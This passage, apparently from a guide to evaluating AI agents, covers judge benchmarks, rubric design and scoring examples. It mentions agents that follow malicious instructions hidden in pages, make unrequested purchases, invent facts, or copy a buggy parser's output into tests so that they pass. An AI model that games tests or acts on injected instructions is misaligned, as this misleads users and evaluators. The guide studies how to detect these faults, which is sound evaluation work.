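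Another way to handle uncontrollable failures is to exclude the affected runs. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-use agents, discarded runs with persistent anti-bot blocks, network failures or frozen screens before labelling, so that a fail would reflect the agent. This is simpler than adding a second score and works well for comparing agents on equal terms. But it removes the runs that show whether an agent reports an obstacle honestly, and it overstates how often a user of a live site would get a result. It can also hide a real weakness if one agent's behaviour triggers more anti-bot blocks than another's.

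### How strictly to read the request

The "reasonable user" test leaves room for disagreement because users differ in which constraints they will relax. Rosset and colleagues ask whether an agent may book a table through OpenTable when the user named Resy, and whether an answer about the location of NeurIPS 2025 may omit its secondary venue in Mexico City. As a working rule, they follow the user's primary intent. Someone who wants a table will usually accept another booking site unless the request rules it out, and most people will forgive $5.95 rounded to $6. Rosset and colleagues assume that users will not forgive an unrequested purchase or an invented fact.

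The rule leaves some cases unclear. The study's list of agent errors includes silently switching away from the platform that the user specified, so an agent that books through OpenTable without mentioning it could pass on outcome and still lose process points. That result is defensible if the evaluator intends it. The request in the rice errand is also ambiguous, because a 2-pound bag holds 907 g, which is close enough to 1 kg for most cooks but too little for a recipe that needs the full amount.

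Rules about permission are easier to set in advance. The Universal Verifier treats the last step before a binding transaction as a critical point. An agent that lacks permission to continue succeeds by stopping there, but if the user told it to pay, stopping fails on both scores. In the rice errand, an agent that places an order therefore fails, even if it orders the right rice. If a request lacks essential information, an agent succeeds by asking the user and fails if it guesses wrong.

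The evaluator has to make similar decisions about which failures were outside the agent's control. "Out of stock" counts as uncontrollable only if the agent searched properly, and a login wall counts only if the shop has no guest cart. The evaluator should write these decisions down before grading and give them to the people who produce the human reference labels. Otherwise, some of the disagreement between the judge and the human labelers will come from how they read the task rather than how they assess what the agent did.

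### AgentRewardBench

AgentRewardBench tests how well judges assess success, side effects and repetition. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The 351 tasks came from five benchmarks. WebArena uses self-hosted sites such as a shop and a forum, VisualWebArena adds tasks that depend on images, and AssistantBench sends agents to the live web. WorkArena and WorkArena++ consist of office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow.

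Six experts on web agents labelled each run for success, for unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, and for loops of actions that made no progress. They discussed ambiguous runs until they agreed. A second annotator agreed with the first about success on 89.3% of one agent's WebArena runs.

The study compared the verdicts of 12 judges with these labels on 1,106 test runs. Three judges followed earlier designs. The other nine used one simple prompt to assess success, side effects and repetition together. These nine differed in their model and in whether it received the final page as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's elements that browsers produce for screen readers. The table shows five of the judges and the benchmarks' own fixed rules.

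| Grader of success | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o with accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 75.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
| AER-C: GPT-4o with a written caption of the final page | 67.7% | 71.9% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL with accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% | 75.0% |
| NNetNav: Llama 3.3 with a summary of changes between pages | 52.5% | 82.4% | 64.1% |

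No judge exceeded 70% precision, so about three in ten of the runs that even the best judge passed were failures. An agent trained on the passed runs would learn from many bad examples. The false-pass rate, which is the share of failed runs that a judge passes, looks less severe. The published results imply that experts passed 295 of the test runs and failed 811, and that the GPT-4o judge passed about 106 of the failures, or 13%. The fixed rules passed only about 32 of the failures, or 4%, but rejected 130 of the 295 successes. For example, one WebArena rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

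The rules' strictness also reversed the order of two agents. Experts put GPT-4o's success rate at 31.3% and Qwen2.5-VL's at 22.3%, whereas the rules gave 16.3% and 19.5%. The GPT-4o judge overestimated both, at 35.3% and 31.7%, but it ranked all four agents as the experts did. A judge with mediocre precision can therefore be good enough to compare agents and still be a poor source of training data, though the evidence for this is one comparison of four agents.

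Precision depended heavily on the benchmark. The same GPT-4o judge reached 94.6% on WorkArena but only 63.0% on VisualWebArena, so its precision on office forms is a poor guide to its precision on shopping tasks that involve images. Many of the errors came from trusting the agent. In one run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column, but the agent opened the second item in the first row. The agent's reasoning identified this as the requested product, and the judge accepted it. In another run, the user asked the agent to buy cereal, but the agent only added it to the cart, and the judge described a purchase that never happened.

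The study tested how the page's representation affects the verdict by running one small judge, GPT-4o mini, on four versions of the evidence. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Final page shown as | Success | Side effects | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot and accessibility tree | 62.1%, 81.7% | 6.5%, 31.9% | 92.5%, 16.8% |
| Accessibility tree only | 61.5%, 86.1% | 7.2%, 70.8% | 78.6%, 46.4% |
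| Screenshot only | 64.5%, 78.3% | 6.6%, 31.9% | 92.3%, 18.5% |
| Neither | 60.7%, 73.9% | 7.2%, 76.4% | 78.1%, 59.1% |

The screenshot gave the highest precision on success, and the accessibility tree gave the highest recall. Providing both gave slightly lower precision than the screenshot alone, which the study attributes to distraction. These gaps are small and may partly be chance, given 350 to 420 passes per version. When the judge had only the agent's actions and reasoning, with no view of the page, its precision fell by less than 4 points. This suggests that it relied mainly on the agent's account even when it had a view of the page.

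These judges date from early 2025, and later ones have passed 70% precision. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the same benchmark for WebJudge, which selects the most relevant screenshots before it decides. With OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge reached 82.0% precision, but its recall was 47.8%, lower than that of the fixed rules. SeekJudge itself, a small model trained to look up evidence one screenshot at a time, reached 74.2% precision and 79.2% recall. Its F1 of 76.6% is only 0.7 points above that of the 2025 GPT-4o judge, so much of the gain in precision came from stricter grading. The benchmark's labels may limit further progress, since Rosset and colleagues dispute some of the experts' passes.

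### Side effects and repetition

The judges in AgentRewardBench did little better than chance at detecting side effects. The recall figures imply that experts found side effects in 72 of the 1,106 test runs, so a judge that flagged every run would have had 6.5% precision. GPT-4o mini had 6.5% to 7.2%. GPT-4o, given the accessibility tree, caught 66 of the 72 but flagged about 860 runs. The most precise judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a screenshot, reached 14.1% precision but missed more than half of the runs with side effects.

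Repetition was much easier to judge. Experts found it in 584 runs, just over half, and when most judges flagged a run as repetitive, they were right about 80% of the time or more. GPT-4o with the accessibility tree caught 97% of the repetitive runs. A loop is visible in the list of actions, so a judge hardly needs to see the page. A script can count exact repeats, as it can with a software agent's rereads, so the judge only has to decide whether the repeats could have helped.

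To recognise a side effect, a judge has to know which actions the task needed and which changes will last after the run. The phrase "could lead to" in AgentRewardBench's question probably made this harder, since it covers almost any stray click. Rosset and colleagues define a side effect more narrowly, as a lasting change, enrolment or addition that the user did not request. With this definition, their judge recorded at most 2 side effects per 100 runs on the three benchmarks mentioned above. Their agents and tasks also differed from AgentRewardBench's, so the definition may explain only part of the difference in results.

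Rosset and colleagues also check for side effects in a separate pass after the other criteria, because a rubric written before the run cannot list everything an agent might do wrong. In one of their examples, the user asked for a comparison of shipping options for a car part at two shops, and the agent added the part to a cart, which a rubric for comparing delivery times would not normally mention. The extra pass adds a criterion for any side effect that the rubric does not already penalise. The process penalty depends on how serious the side effect is, and the outcome is almost always marked as a failure. They credit their judge's accuracy to the design as a whole, so the value of this pass alone is uncertain.

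A practical version would first list the actions that changed something beyond the agent's own view of the page, such as submitted forms, sent messages, new cart items and altered settings. The judge would then decide whether the request called for each action. It should also consider what prompted the action. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) names three sources of unrequested actions: malicious instructions hidden in a page, a misreading of where the task ends, and faulty reasoning. An agent that followed an instruction hidden in a product review needs a different remedy from one that thought "compare" meant "buy".

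Even a good judge will raise many false alarms because side effects are rare. Suppose 6.5% of runs have a side effect, and a judge catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Only 56% of its flags will be correct. Flagged runs are therefore worth reviewing before they lower an agent's score.

Scripts can help detect side effects where the evaluator controls the environment. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, has separate side-effect checks for some of them. In one run, an agent uploaded a project to GitLab and exposed a secret access key in one of the files. A check that covered only whether the upload succeeded would have missed the exposed key.

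### Labelling progress step by step

The Universal Verifier's process score summarises a whole run. In *OSWorld-Pro*, published in September 2026, Wang and colleagues instead label every step. The tasks are desktop jobs on Linux and not web errands, but the method could be applied to either. A language model divided the 305 tasks into subgoals, and annotators corrected the list, which has 2,814 in all. The study kept only tasks whose subgoals depend on one another in sequence. For each step, annotators answered four questions in order:

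1. Target: which subgoal is the agent working on, if any?
2. Feasibility: can the agent complete this subgoal in the current environment?
3. Progress: did the step visibly advance the subgoal?
4. Completion: did the step complete the subgoal for the first time?

If a subgoal is infeasible, the answers on progress and completion must be "no". The guidelines also cover common unclear cases. For example, rechecking a finished subgoal is not progress, and tidying up afterwards does not count as completing it again.

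In the rice errand, a click on "Add to cart" that leads to a login wall would target the last subgoal. The agent has no account, so that subgoal is infeasible and the click counts as neither progress nor completion. If the agent clicks the button eight more times, eight more steps are labeled as spent on an infeasible subgoal. The study reports these steps separately. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 39.8 steps on each infeasible subgoal it attempted, compared with 9.5 for Claude Opus 5.

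The table shows how reliably people and the best judge, GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning setting, assigned the four labels. Kappa measures agreement between the annotator and a reviewer who first labelled the run without seeing the annotator's work. The other columns show macro-F1 scores against the annotators' labels.

| Label | Kappa between people | Second person | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
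| Target | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Feasibility | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Progress | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Completion | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

People agreed closely on all four, far more than the web annotators who gave each whole run a single process verdict. Detailed guidelines and narrow questions probably explain some of the difference. Reviewers' feedback may also have contributed, if the comparison used labels that annotators had revised in response.

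The judge's completion score is inflated because the study scores each label only where the judge got the previous label right. Still, the judge was right about the final status of 94.1% of subgoals, close to the second person's 95.6%.

The judge's low score for feasibility matters for any process score because that label roughly separates failures the agent could control from those it couldn't. People marked the targeted subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of steps, while GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% at the highest reasoning setting. A judge that marks too few subgoals as infeasible would tend to penalize the agent for obstacles that nobody could have passed. Part of the difficulty is real uncertainty, since a menu option may seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu. A web rubric can reduce this uncertainty by specifying what evidence establishes an obstacle,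 such as screenshots of the login page and of the failed attempt to continue as a guest.

### Grading steps or the end state

Grading the end state means checking the result of a run, regardless of how the agent reached it. *OSWorld 2.0* uses an average of 27 checkpoints per task, which the agent may satisfy in any order, so partial credit does not require step labels. The best agent completed 20.6% of the tasks in full and earned 54.8% of the available credit. Scripts handle most of the checkpoints, and model judges contribute 11.53% of the total score.

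The main advantage of grading the end state is that any valid route can pass. An agent could find the rice through the search box, the category menu or a list of past orders, and a rubric that required a search would wrongly penalise the other two. *OSWorld-Pro* avoids much of this problem by excluding tasks without a fixed sequence of subgoals, but many web tasks can be done in several orders. End-state grading also takes less work, since nobody has to label hundreds of steps. On a live site, though, the evaluator may have only the last few screenshots as evidence of the final state.

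Step labels explain a result better because they show where a run went wrong, how much effort it wasted, and whether the agent reached the right state by forbidden means. They can also change how agents rank. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Claude Opus 4.8 completed every feasible subgoal in 77.7% of tasks, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5.6-Sol. But GPT-5.6-Sol completed more of the feasible subgoals overall (93.1%, compared with 86.7% for Opus 4.8) and needed fewer steps per subgoal. GPT-5.6-Sol was also the judge. Wang and colleagues discount the risk that it favored itself because it ranked four other models above itself on whole tasks, but the three GPT-5.6 models took the top three places on subgoals, so the concern remains.

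Judges are much less reliable at identifying which steps were mistakes than at scoring whole runs. Wan and colleagues had people mark every step as correct or incorrect in runs on 278 tasks, chosen because the screenshots left the outcome unclear. About 500 of the 5,634 steps were errors. The best judge at this found 43.0% of the errors, and 48.7% of the steps it flagged were errors. Its F1 was 45.7% for faulty steps and 74.9% for whole runs. Rare errors depress F1, and these cases were deliberately hard, but a judge that misses more than half of the errors cannot support a detailed account of where an agent went wrong.

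Noisy step scores may still be useful when averaged. The same study trained an agent on slide-editing tasks with different rewards and tested it on new tasks. Its success rate was 30.4% with the benchmark's own rules as the reward, 35.9% with the judge's pass or fail, and 33.6% with the judge's graded score for the whole run. Adding the average of the judge's step scores to the graded score raised success to 38.8%. Repeated training runs varied by about 2 points, so the 2.9-point lead over pass or fail may be chance.

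For most web evaluations, the end state should decide whether the run passed, and side effects should be checked separately. A few milestones can then show how far a failed run got. In the rice errand, these might be finding the organic rice, checking whether it is in stock and choosing the right amount. A judge can confirm each one from a screenshot without grading every click. Step labels are worth collecting when a team needs to know why an agent fails, but whoever reads them should check a sample by hand before acting on them.

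## Writing the criteria

A judge can't consistently grade a dimension as broad as "quality of the tests", so the evaluator breaks it into criteria that the judge can check against the record of one run. Evaluators can reuse some criteria across tasks, such as the fault list from Bhandari and colleagues, but they need to write new ones for the requirements specific to each request.

### From requirements to criteria

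The writing takes five steps:

1. Collect the requirements from the request, from the project or site the agent works on, and from experts' reviews of similar work.
2. Split them until each criterion makes one statement that a judge can check.
3. Remove overlaps, so that one mistake does not cost points twice.
4. State the evidence that settles each criterion, such as a test result, a screenshot of the cart or a line in the log.
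5. Mark the criteria that apply only under a condition, and write the condition down.

Rubric writers can easily stop splitting criteria too early. Microsoft's *Building AX evals that actually work* (2026), a guide to testing how well coding agents use a company's technology, gives "The code should use proper error handling" as a criterion that two reviewers would grade differently. Its suggested replacement requires code that calls outside services to handle network errors separately from application errors, retry after a network error with growing delays, and pass application errors on with their original error code. This is much clearer, but it still combines several requirements. An agent that meets all of them except preserving the error code fails the whole criterion, and the verdict alone doesn't show why.

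The guide's later examples are narrower and give each check its own conditions for a pass, a fail and a skip. For instance, an application passes a check on secret keys if it loads them from environment variables or a secrets manager, and fails if they appear as plain text in the source code. The judge skips the check if the application uses no keys.

The judge also has to be able to check each criterion from the evidence it receives. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026), the judge reads a patch but cannot run it, so the rubrics exclude criteria such as whether the code "no longer raises" an error, unless something visible in the patch directly implies it. A judge that can run code could use the same criterion.

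The agent should not see the finished rubric. Microsoft reports that some teams put the rubric in the same prompt as the task, so the evaluation partly tests whether the agent can follow a rubric.

### Three faults in model-written rubrics

Rosset and colleagues had a model write the rubric for each web task, and had to correct several faults in these rubrics while building the Universal Verifier. One fault was the phantom criterion, a requirement that the task never stated. In one task, the user asked for a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite, and then for Spotify songs by any of the artists performing there. The table shows a successful run's scores under the old and improved rubrics.

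| Criterion | Old rubric | Improved rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Event name, date, time and place | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Ticket price | 0/1 | Removed |
| Link to the event page | 0/1 | Removed |
| Names of the performers | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Spotify search for at least one artist | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Three to five songs per artist searched | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Links to the songs or artist | 0/1 | Removed |
| Total | 5/9 = 0.56 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

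The agent earned 5 points both times, but removing the three phantom criteria raised its score above 0.8, the study's threshold for success. The improved rubric still isn't perfect because it specifies three to five songs, which the user never asked for.

In another example, the user asked for a cheap, well-rated hotel in Jakarta and the name and address of the nearest coffee shop. The old rubric also required the hotel's address and the total price of the stay, and the run scored 2 out of 8. Removing those two criteria would have raised the score only to 2 out of 4. The run scored 9 out of 9 under the improved rubric because that rubric also replaced the criterion for identifying the hotel, on which the run had earned no points.

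To prevent phantom criteria, Rosset and colleagues tell the model to include only what the task requires and not to grade information the user did not request. A criterion can also measure the wrong thing. If the user asks how many people work remotely, a criterion about the number of remote job postings can pass a wrong answer. The automated research agent that continued their work added a rule against such substitutions.

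Overlapping criteria caused a second kind of error, in which the agent lost points several times for one mistake. In one task, the agent had to list the members of NSYNC and the Backstreet Boys and find the net worth of the member with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick.

| Version | Last criterion | Result for this agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before (invented for comparison) | Reports Kirkpatrick's net worth | Loses points again for choosing the wrong name |
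| After (as in the Universal Verifier, reworded) | Reports the net worth of the member it identified | Can earn full points |

As a general rule, the judge should evaluate each action by the information the agent had when it acted. If an agent looks up the money correctly but makes a mistake comparing the names, its answer is still wrong, so the outcome score is a failure. The process score shows that the mistake was in the comparison, not the lookup.

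The third fault came from writing the rubric after seeing the run. In early versions, a single model call wrote and scored the criteria, and the model tended to choose criteria the agent had already met. Suppose an agent in the rice errand never looks for organic rice and puts ordinary rice in the cart. A model that has seen this run might write "puts 1 kg of rice in the cart", which the agent passes, while one that has seen only the request is more likely to include "checks whether organic rice is in stock", which the agent fails. Rosset and colleagues now generate the rubric from the task alone and score it in a separate step. After the run, the judge may decide which conditions were met and add unrequested side effects to the rubric, but should not otherwise change the requirements.

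They attribute roughly half of the judge's gain in kappa during development to good rubric design. They call this estimate anecdotal and did not publish a test that changed only the rubric instructions. The examples make a large effect plausible, since a phantom criterion can turn a success into a failure even when the judge reads the evidence correctly.

### Criteria that depend on a condition

Some requirements apply only under certain conditions. In a task from the same study, the user asked for the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi on two dates, or for a statement that no flights were available. The rubric assigned 2 points for running the search, 7 for establishing whether direct flights existed, and 4 for reporting the seat price if they did. Flights existed, and the agent earned 10 of 13 points, losing 3 on the seat price. If there had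 been no flights, the seat-price criterion would not have counted, and the same work on the other two would have scored 9 out of 9.

The condition should not let an agent avoid a criterion by skipping the work. For example, if the request was to connect an application to a paid service that requires a key, an agent that never makes the connection has no key to mishandle, so the judge skips the check on secret keys. This is harmless if another criterion covers the connection. If none does, the unfinished application scores higher than a finished one with a small flaw. Microsoft advises skipping a criterion when a verdict would be meaningless, not when it would merely be difficult.

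### Experts and models as rubric writers

Experts know which mistakes matter, but their time is expensive. A model can write a rubric for every task in a large benchmark, but it may lack enough knowledge of the technology. Microsoft points out that the judge probably has the same gaps in knowledge as the agent. If the criterion is "uses the SDK correctly" (an SDK is a company's kit of code for developers), the judge relies on its own incomplete knowledge of correct use and passes code that does not work. For proprietary technology, Microsoft recommends that a person write the criteria or at least correct a model's draft.

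There is some evidence that human revision helps. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025), Sherry Shi and colleagues gave a model the correct fix for each bug, had it draft a rubric, and had developers revise the draft. According to Gerek and colleagues, the judge agreed less with human raters when it used the unrevised draft. But the raters had used the revised rubric, so some of the difference may come from grading against different criteria.

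For web tasks, a model that sees only the request can write good criteria, because the request states most of the requirements. Which model writes them seems to matter less than the instructions it follows. Rosset and colleagues tested six other models as judges, first with each model's own rubrics and then with rubrics written by GPT-5.2. Switching to GPT-5.2's rubrics changed kappa by −0.03 to +0.09 for process and −0.02 to +0.07 for outcome. Outcome kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 across repeated runs with identical prompts, so many of these differences may be due to chance.

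A bug report rarely mentions the classes, conventions and callers that a good fix has to respect. A model that writes a rubric from the report alone has to leave them out or guess at them.

### Agentic Rubrics

In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an agent read the repository before writing the rubric. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, could search and open files but could not see the hidden tests, the reference fix or the project's later history. It wrote criteria on four axes and gave each criterion a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (essential). The examples below come from a bug that crashed Matplotlib, a plotting library, when users saved a figure with a small inset plot and tight margins.

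| Axis | Criteria requested | What it covers | Example, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| File change | 4–8 | Edits are small, local and sufficient | Adds no unnecessary imports |
| Spec alignment | 3–6 | The patch does what the issue asks | The fix works when the user saves with tight margins |
| Integrity | 3–6 | No weakened tests, mass renaming or needless changes to dependencies | The function for creating insets keeps its parameters |
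| Runtime | 3–6 | The code implies the intended behaviour | The inset keeps its position and size |

GPT-5 then read the issue, a patch and the rubric, and marked each criterion 0 or 1 without running the code. The score was the weighted share of criteria met.

The experiment tested whether this score could pick a good patch from many. For each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding model produced 16 candidate patches, and each method chose one. The table shows how often each method's choice passed the hidden tests.

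| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Patch most similar to the other candidates | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Model's direct estimate of correctness | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Best possible choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

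The rubrics beat the best alternative by 3.5 and 4.0 percentage points and closed 63% and 56% of the gap between a random choice and the best possible one. They were also cheaper than the other methods that sent an agent into the repository. Writing a rubric and grading 16 patches cost about $0.29 per problem, compared with $0.52 for tests and $0.74 for a comparison patch.

The rubric scores of the Qwen3-32B patches had an ROC-AUC of 0.886 against the tests. This is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, where 0.5 is chance. The figure pools patches from all the problems, so it may partly reflect differences between easy and hard problems. Someone choosing among patches for a single bug needs to know how well the scores separate passing patches from failing ones for that bug.

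Raghavendra and colleagues measured the value of reading the repository by having the same model write rubrics from the issue alone. The success rate fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B, to 36.6%, and by 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder. For Qwen3-32B, the rubric lost its advantage and did slightly worse than a direct estimate of correctness. The 1.4-point drop may be due to chance, since the sampling error on each success rate is about 2.2 points.

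Access to the repository made the criteria more concrete. For one problem, the model without access wrote "Targets code paths handling relational operators in the parser without touching unrelated operators". With access, it wrote that the patch adds a `visit_Compare` method to a particular class. A judge can check the second criterion quickly, but a correct fix might not add that method.

The rubric writer's ability also mattered here. For the Qwen3-Coder patches, rubrics written by leading models of the time gave success rates of about 54%. Those written by Qwen3-32B gave about 43%, which is not much better than choosing at random. When GPT-5 graded the same criteria five times, its verdict varied on 2% of those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9% of those written by Qwen3-32B.

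### Criteria that reject correct work

Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 audit patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, in a sample of 100 problems. It classed 54% of the rubric failures as useful, mostly because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. It classed the other 46% as not useful, and the reasons included criteria that demanded one particular solution, repeated another criterion or contradicted the task. Where the rubric and the tests agreed, it found 78% of the rubric's judgments useful. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so the audit may repeat the judge's mistakes, and the study reports no human check of these labels.

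The Matplotlib rubric contains both kinds of criterion. One candidate patch stopped the crash by returning an empty box instead of the inset's real dimensions. It passed the tests, but Matplotlib then ignored the inset when setting the margins. The patch failed the criterion about position and size. But three other criteria required the patch to set the same internal attribute, `self.figure`, before a certain call. A correct fix that got the missing object another way would fail all three, even though the instructions for writing rubrics prohibit double counting.

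Gerek and colleagues adapted the method to reduce this problem. They tell the rubric-writing agent to accept any correct implementation and not to require a particular function or location unless the task does. The agent can treat a criterion as essential, with a weight of 3, only if a patch must meet it to be correct. Criteria about tests or documentation can have a weight of at most 1.

On 400 SWE-bench Verified problems with both passing and failing patches, Gerek and colleagues' score ranked a passing patch above a failing one for the same problem 82.6% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 87.2% for passing patches that resembled the reference fix and 76.3% for those written differently. This gap suggests that some criteria still favour one solution, though the team could not rule out that the models remembered the reference fixes from training.

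Grading a known good solution is an easy way to test a new rubric. The reference fixes scored 0.814 on average, and 9.4% of them scored below 0.5. Each lost point could come from an unnecessary criterion, a real weakness in the reference, or a mistake by the judge, and someone has to read the criterion to find out which. Reference fixes had averaged 0.823 under the original Agentic Rubrics, so the new instructions did not clearly solve the problem, although the two studies used different models.

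Rubrics also become less informative as agents improve. Among the 15 systems in the study, passing patches outscored failing ones on average by 0.48 for the weakest system and 0.06 for the strongest. A strong agent's failed patch usually meets most of the requirements, so general criteria about scope and style are unlikely to expose its one serious fault.

Evaluators should also write a rubric once and use it for every agent they compare. When Gerek and colleagues generated three rubrics for the same task, a patch's score differed by about 0.11 on average from one rubric to another. Scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with the same rubric.

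### Deriving a rubric from expert reviews

Experts have often already stated the requirements in reviews of earlier work. *SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses such reviews to test whether agents can improve a software design before anyone writes the code. Its 58 tasks come from seven open-source projects, including Linux, Kubernetes and Python. These projects discuss major changes through requests for comments (RFCs), in which a contributor publishes a proposal and maintainers criticise it until they agree on a design. The agent sees the original proposal and the code as it stood at the time, and has to find the problems and propose revisions. The rubric records what the maintainers found and decided.

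Three models from different companies each read the proposal and its discussion and independently draft yes/no criteria, so they are less likely to miss an important point in a long thread. Another model call merges the drafts. Further calls rate each criterion on ten qualities and revise the weak ones. These qualities include whether the criterion is based on the discussion, makes only one point, and adds something no other criterion covers. Each criterion must also state which near misses earn no credit.

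After several rounds of automatic checking, two researchers reviewed all 1,709 criteria against the discussions. They revised 195, split 96, merged 46 and dropped 75, so 24% of the criteria needed human correction. The final set had 1,726. One of the dropped criteria required an output mechanism that reviewers had only suggested, which made it a phantom criterion like those in the web rubrics.

A model next groups the criteria into a tree by topic. Three models weight each branch and criterion from 1 to 3 relative to its neighbours. A majority vote settles each weight, and the researchers inspect the results and break ties. A branch's score is the weighted mean of the scores beneath it. A topic's weight in the total therefore depends on its importance, whereas in a flat list a topic with many criteria would dominate.

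In one task, a proposal let each application set its own timeout while it waited for computing resources. Experts objected that one application could hold resources that others needed, and they removed the setting. The rubric has separate criteria for finding the problem and for proposing the fix. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed removing the setting, but its reason was that the setting was poorly specified. It met two of the four criteria in that branch of the rubric, with weights of 2 and 3 out of a total of 9, so it scored 5/9, or 0.56.

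Expert reviews don't contain every valid criticism, so *SLR-Eval* neither rewards nor penalizes a suggestion that matches nothing in the rubric. It subtracts points only if the agent contradicts what the experts decided. Weighting every criterion equally barely changed the ranking of agents (the correlation with the original ranking was 0.993), so a team with limited time should probably spend more of it on the criteria than on the weights.

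### A rubric for the date parser

For the invented date-parser task, the evaluator decided that the request doesn't cover the compact form, 2026W496, so the rubric doesn't mention it.

| Criterion | Weight | Source of the requirement | Evidence for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO week dates parse correctly | 3 | The request | A script gets the right date for ordinary weeks and weeks around New Year, and an error for 2026-W54-1 |
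| Existing formats still parse | 3 | The project's current behaviour | The existing tests give the same results as before |
| The new tests take their expected values from the standard | 2 | The request for tests, and reviewers' experience of tests that prove nothing | The log shows that the agent worked out the dates without copying the parser's output; a patch without new tests fails |
| Edits stay within the parser and its tests | 1 | The maintainers' preference for small changes | The list of changed files |
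| The final message is accurate | 1 | The user's need to rely on the report | Every claim about what the agent did or saw matches the log |

The tests have a weight of 2 here because this user asked for them, although Gerek and colleagues would cap most criteria about tests at 1. The evaluator needs some knowledge of the repository to apply the limit on edits. If the project registers its date formats in a separate file, the evaluator should count that file as part of the parser, or a correct patch will lose a point.

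The rubric has one criterion for all the week dates. If each of four test dates had its own criterion with a weight of 3, week dates would make up 12 of 19 points instead of 3 of 10. When the evaluator splits a requirement, the parts should share its weight unless the requirement deserves more.

Suppose two agents submit patches whose parsers wrongly count weeks from 1 January. The first agent copies its parser's wrong date into its tests and truthfully reports that they pass. With no other faults, it scores 0 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 5 out of 10. The second works out the expected date from the standard, sees its test fail and reports the failure. It scores 0 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, although its patch is still wrong. If the rubric had required the new tests to pass, it would have rewarded the first agent for copying the date and penalised the second twice for the same fault.

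### A rubric for the rice errand

The table adds conditions and evidence to the four criteria already used for the rice errand. It also adds a fifth criterion for when the shop has neither kind of rice.

| Criterion | Points | Applies if | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finds out whether organic rice is in stock | 4 | Always | Search results or a product page |
| It chooses 1 kg of organic rice | 3 | Organic rice is in stock | Product page and quantity |
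| It chooses 1 kg of ordinary rice | 3 | Only ordinary rice is in stock | Product page and quantity |
| It puts the product it chose in the cart | 3 | Either kind is in stock | The cart after the last change |
| It reports that neither kind is available | 6 | Neither kind is in stock | Searches for both kinds, and the final message |

The fifth criterion is worth 6 points so that a run in such a shop is also scored out of 10. Following the instruction not to check out earns no points, because an agent could earn them by doing nothing. The separate check for side effects covers that instruction.

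Now suppose organic rice is in stock, but the agent chooses a 1 kg bag of organic rice mixed with lentils and puts it in the cart. The outcome is a failure, but the process score depends on how the evaluator words the criterion for adding the item to the cart.

| Wording of the cart criterion | Stock check | Choice | Cart | Process score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1 kg of organic rice is in the cart" | 4/4 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 4/10 |
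| "The product the agent chose is in the cart" | 4/4 | 0/3 | 3/3 | 7/10 |

The independent wording deducts points only for the wrong choice, which is the agent's only mistake.

Conditions and independent scoring can conflict. Suppose the agent misspells "organic", finds nothing, and puts ordinary rice in the cart, but a later screenshot shows organic rice in stock. If the condition depends on the real stock, the criterion for organic rice applies and the agent scores 0 + 0 + 3 = 3. If it depends on what the agent believed, the criterion for ordinary rice applies and the agent scores 0 + 3 + 3 = 6. The higher score fits the rule against penalising one error twice, since the choice followed from the failed search. The evaluator can add this to the rubric: "If the stock check was wrong, grade the choice by what the agent had found."

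## Wording, scales and weights

Two criteria can express the same intent and still lead to different verdicts. An evaluator who wants the date-parser agent to report honestly could write "The log supports every claim in the closing message" or "The log contradicts no claim in the closing message". Suppose the agent says the new parser is as fast as the old one, and the log has no evidence either way. The message fails the first criterion and passes the second. The judge's general instructions, the scale and the rule for combining grades can also change a score, even when the evaluator's intent is the same.

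### Strict and flexible instructions

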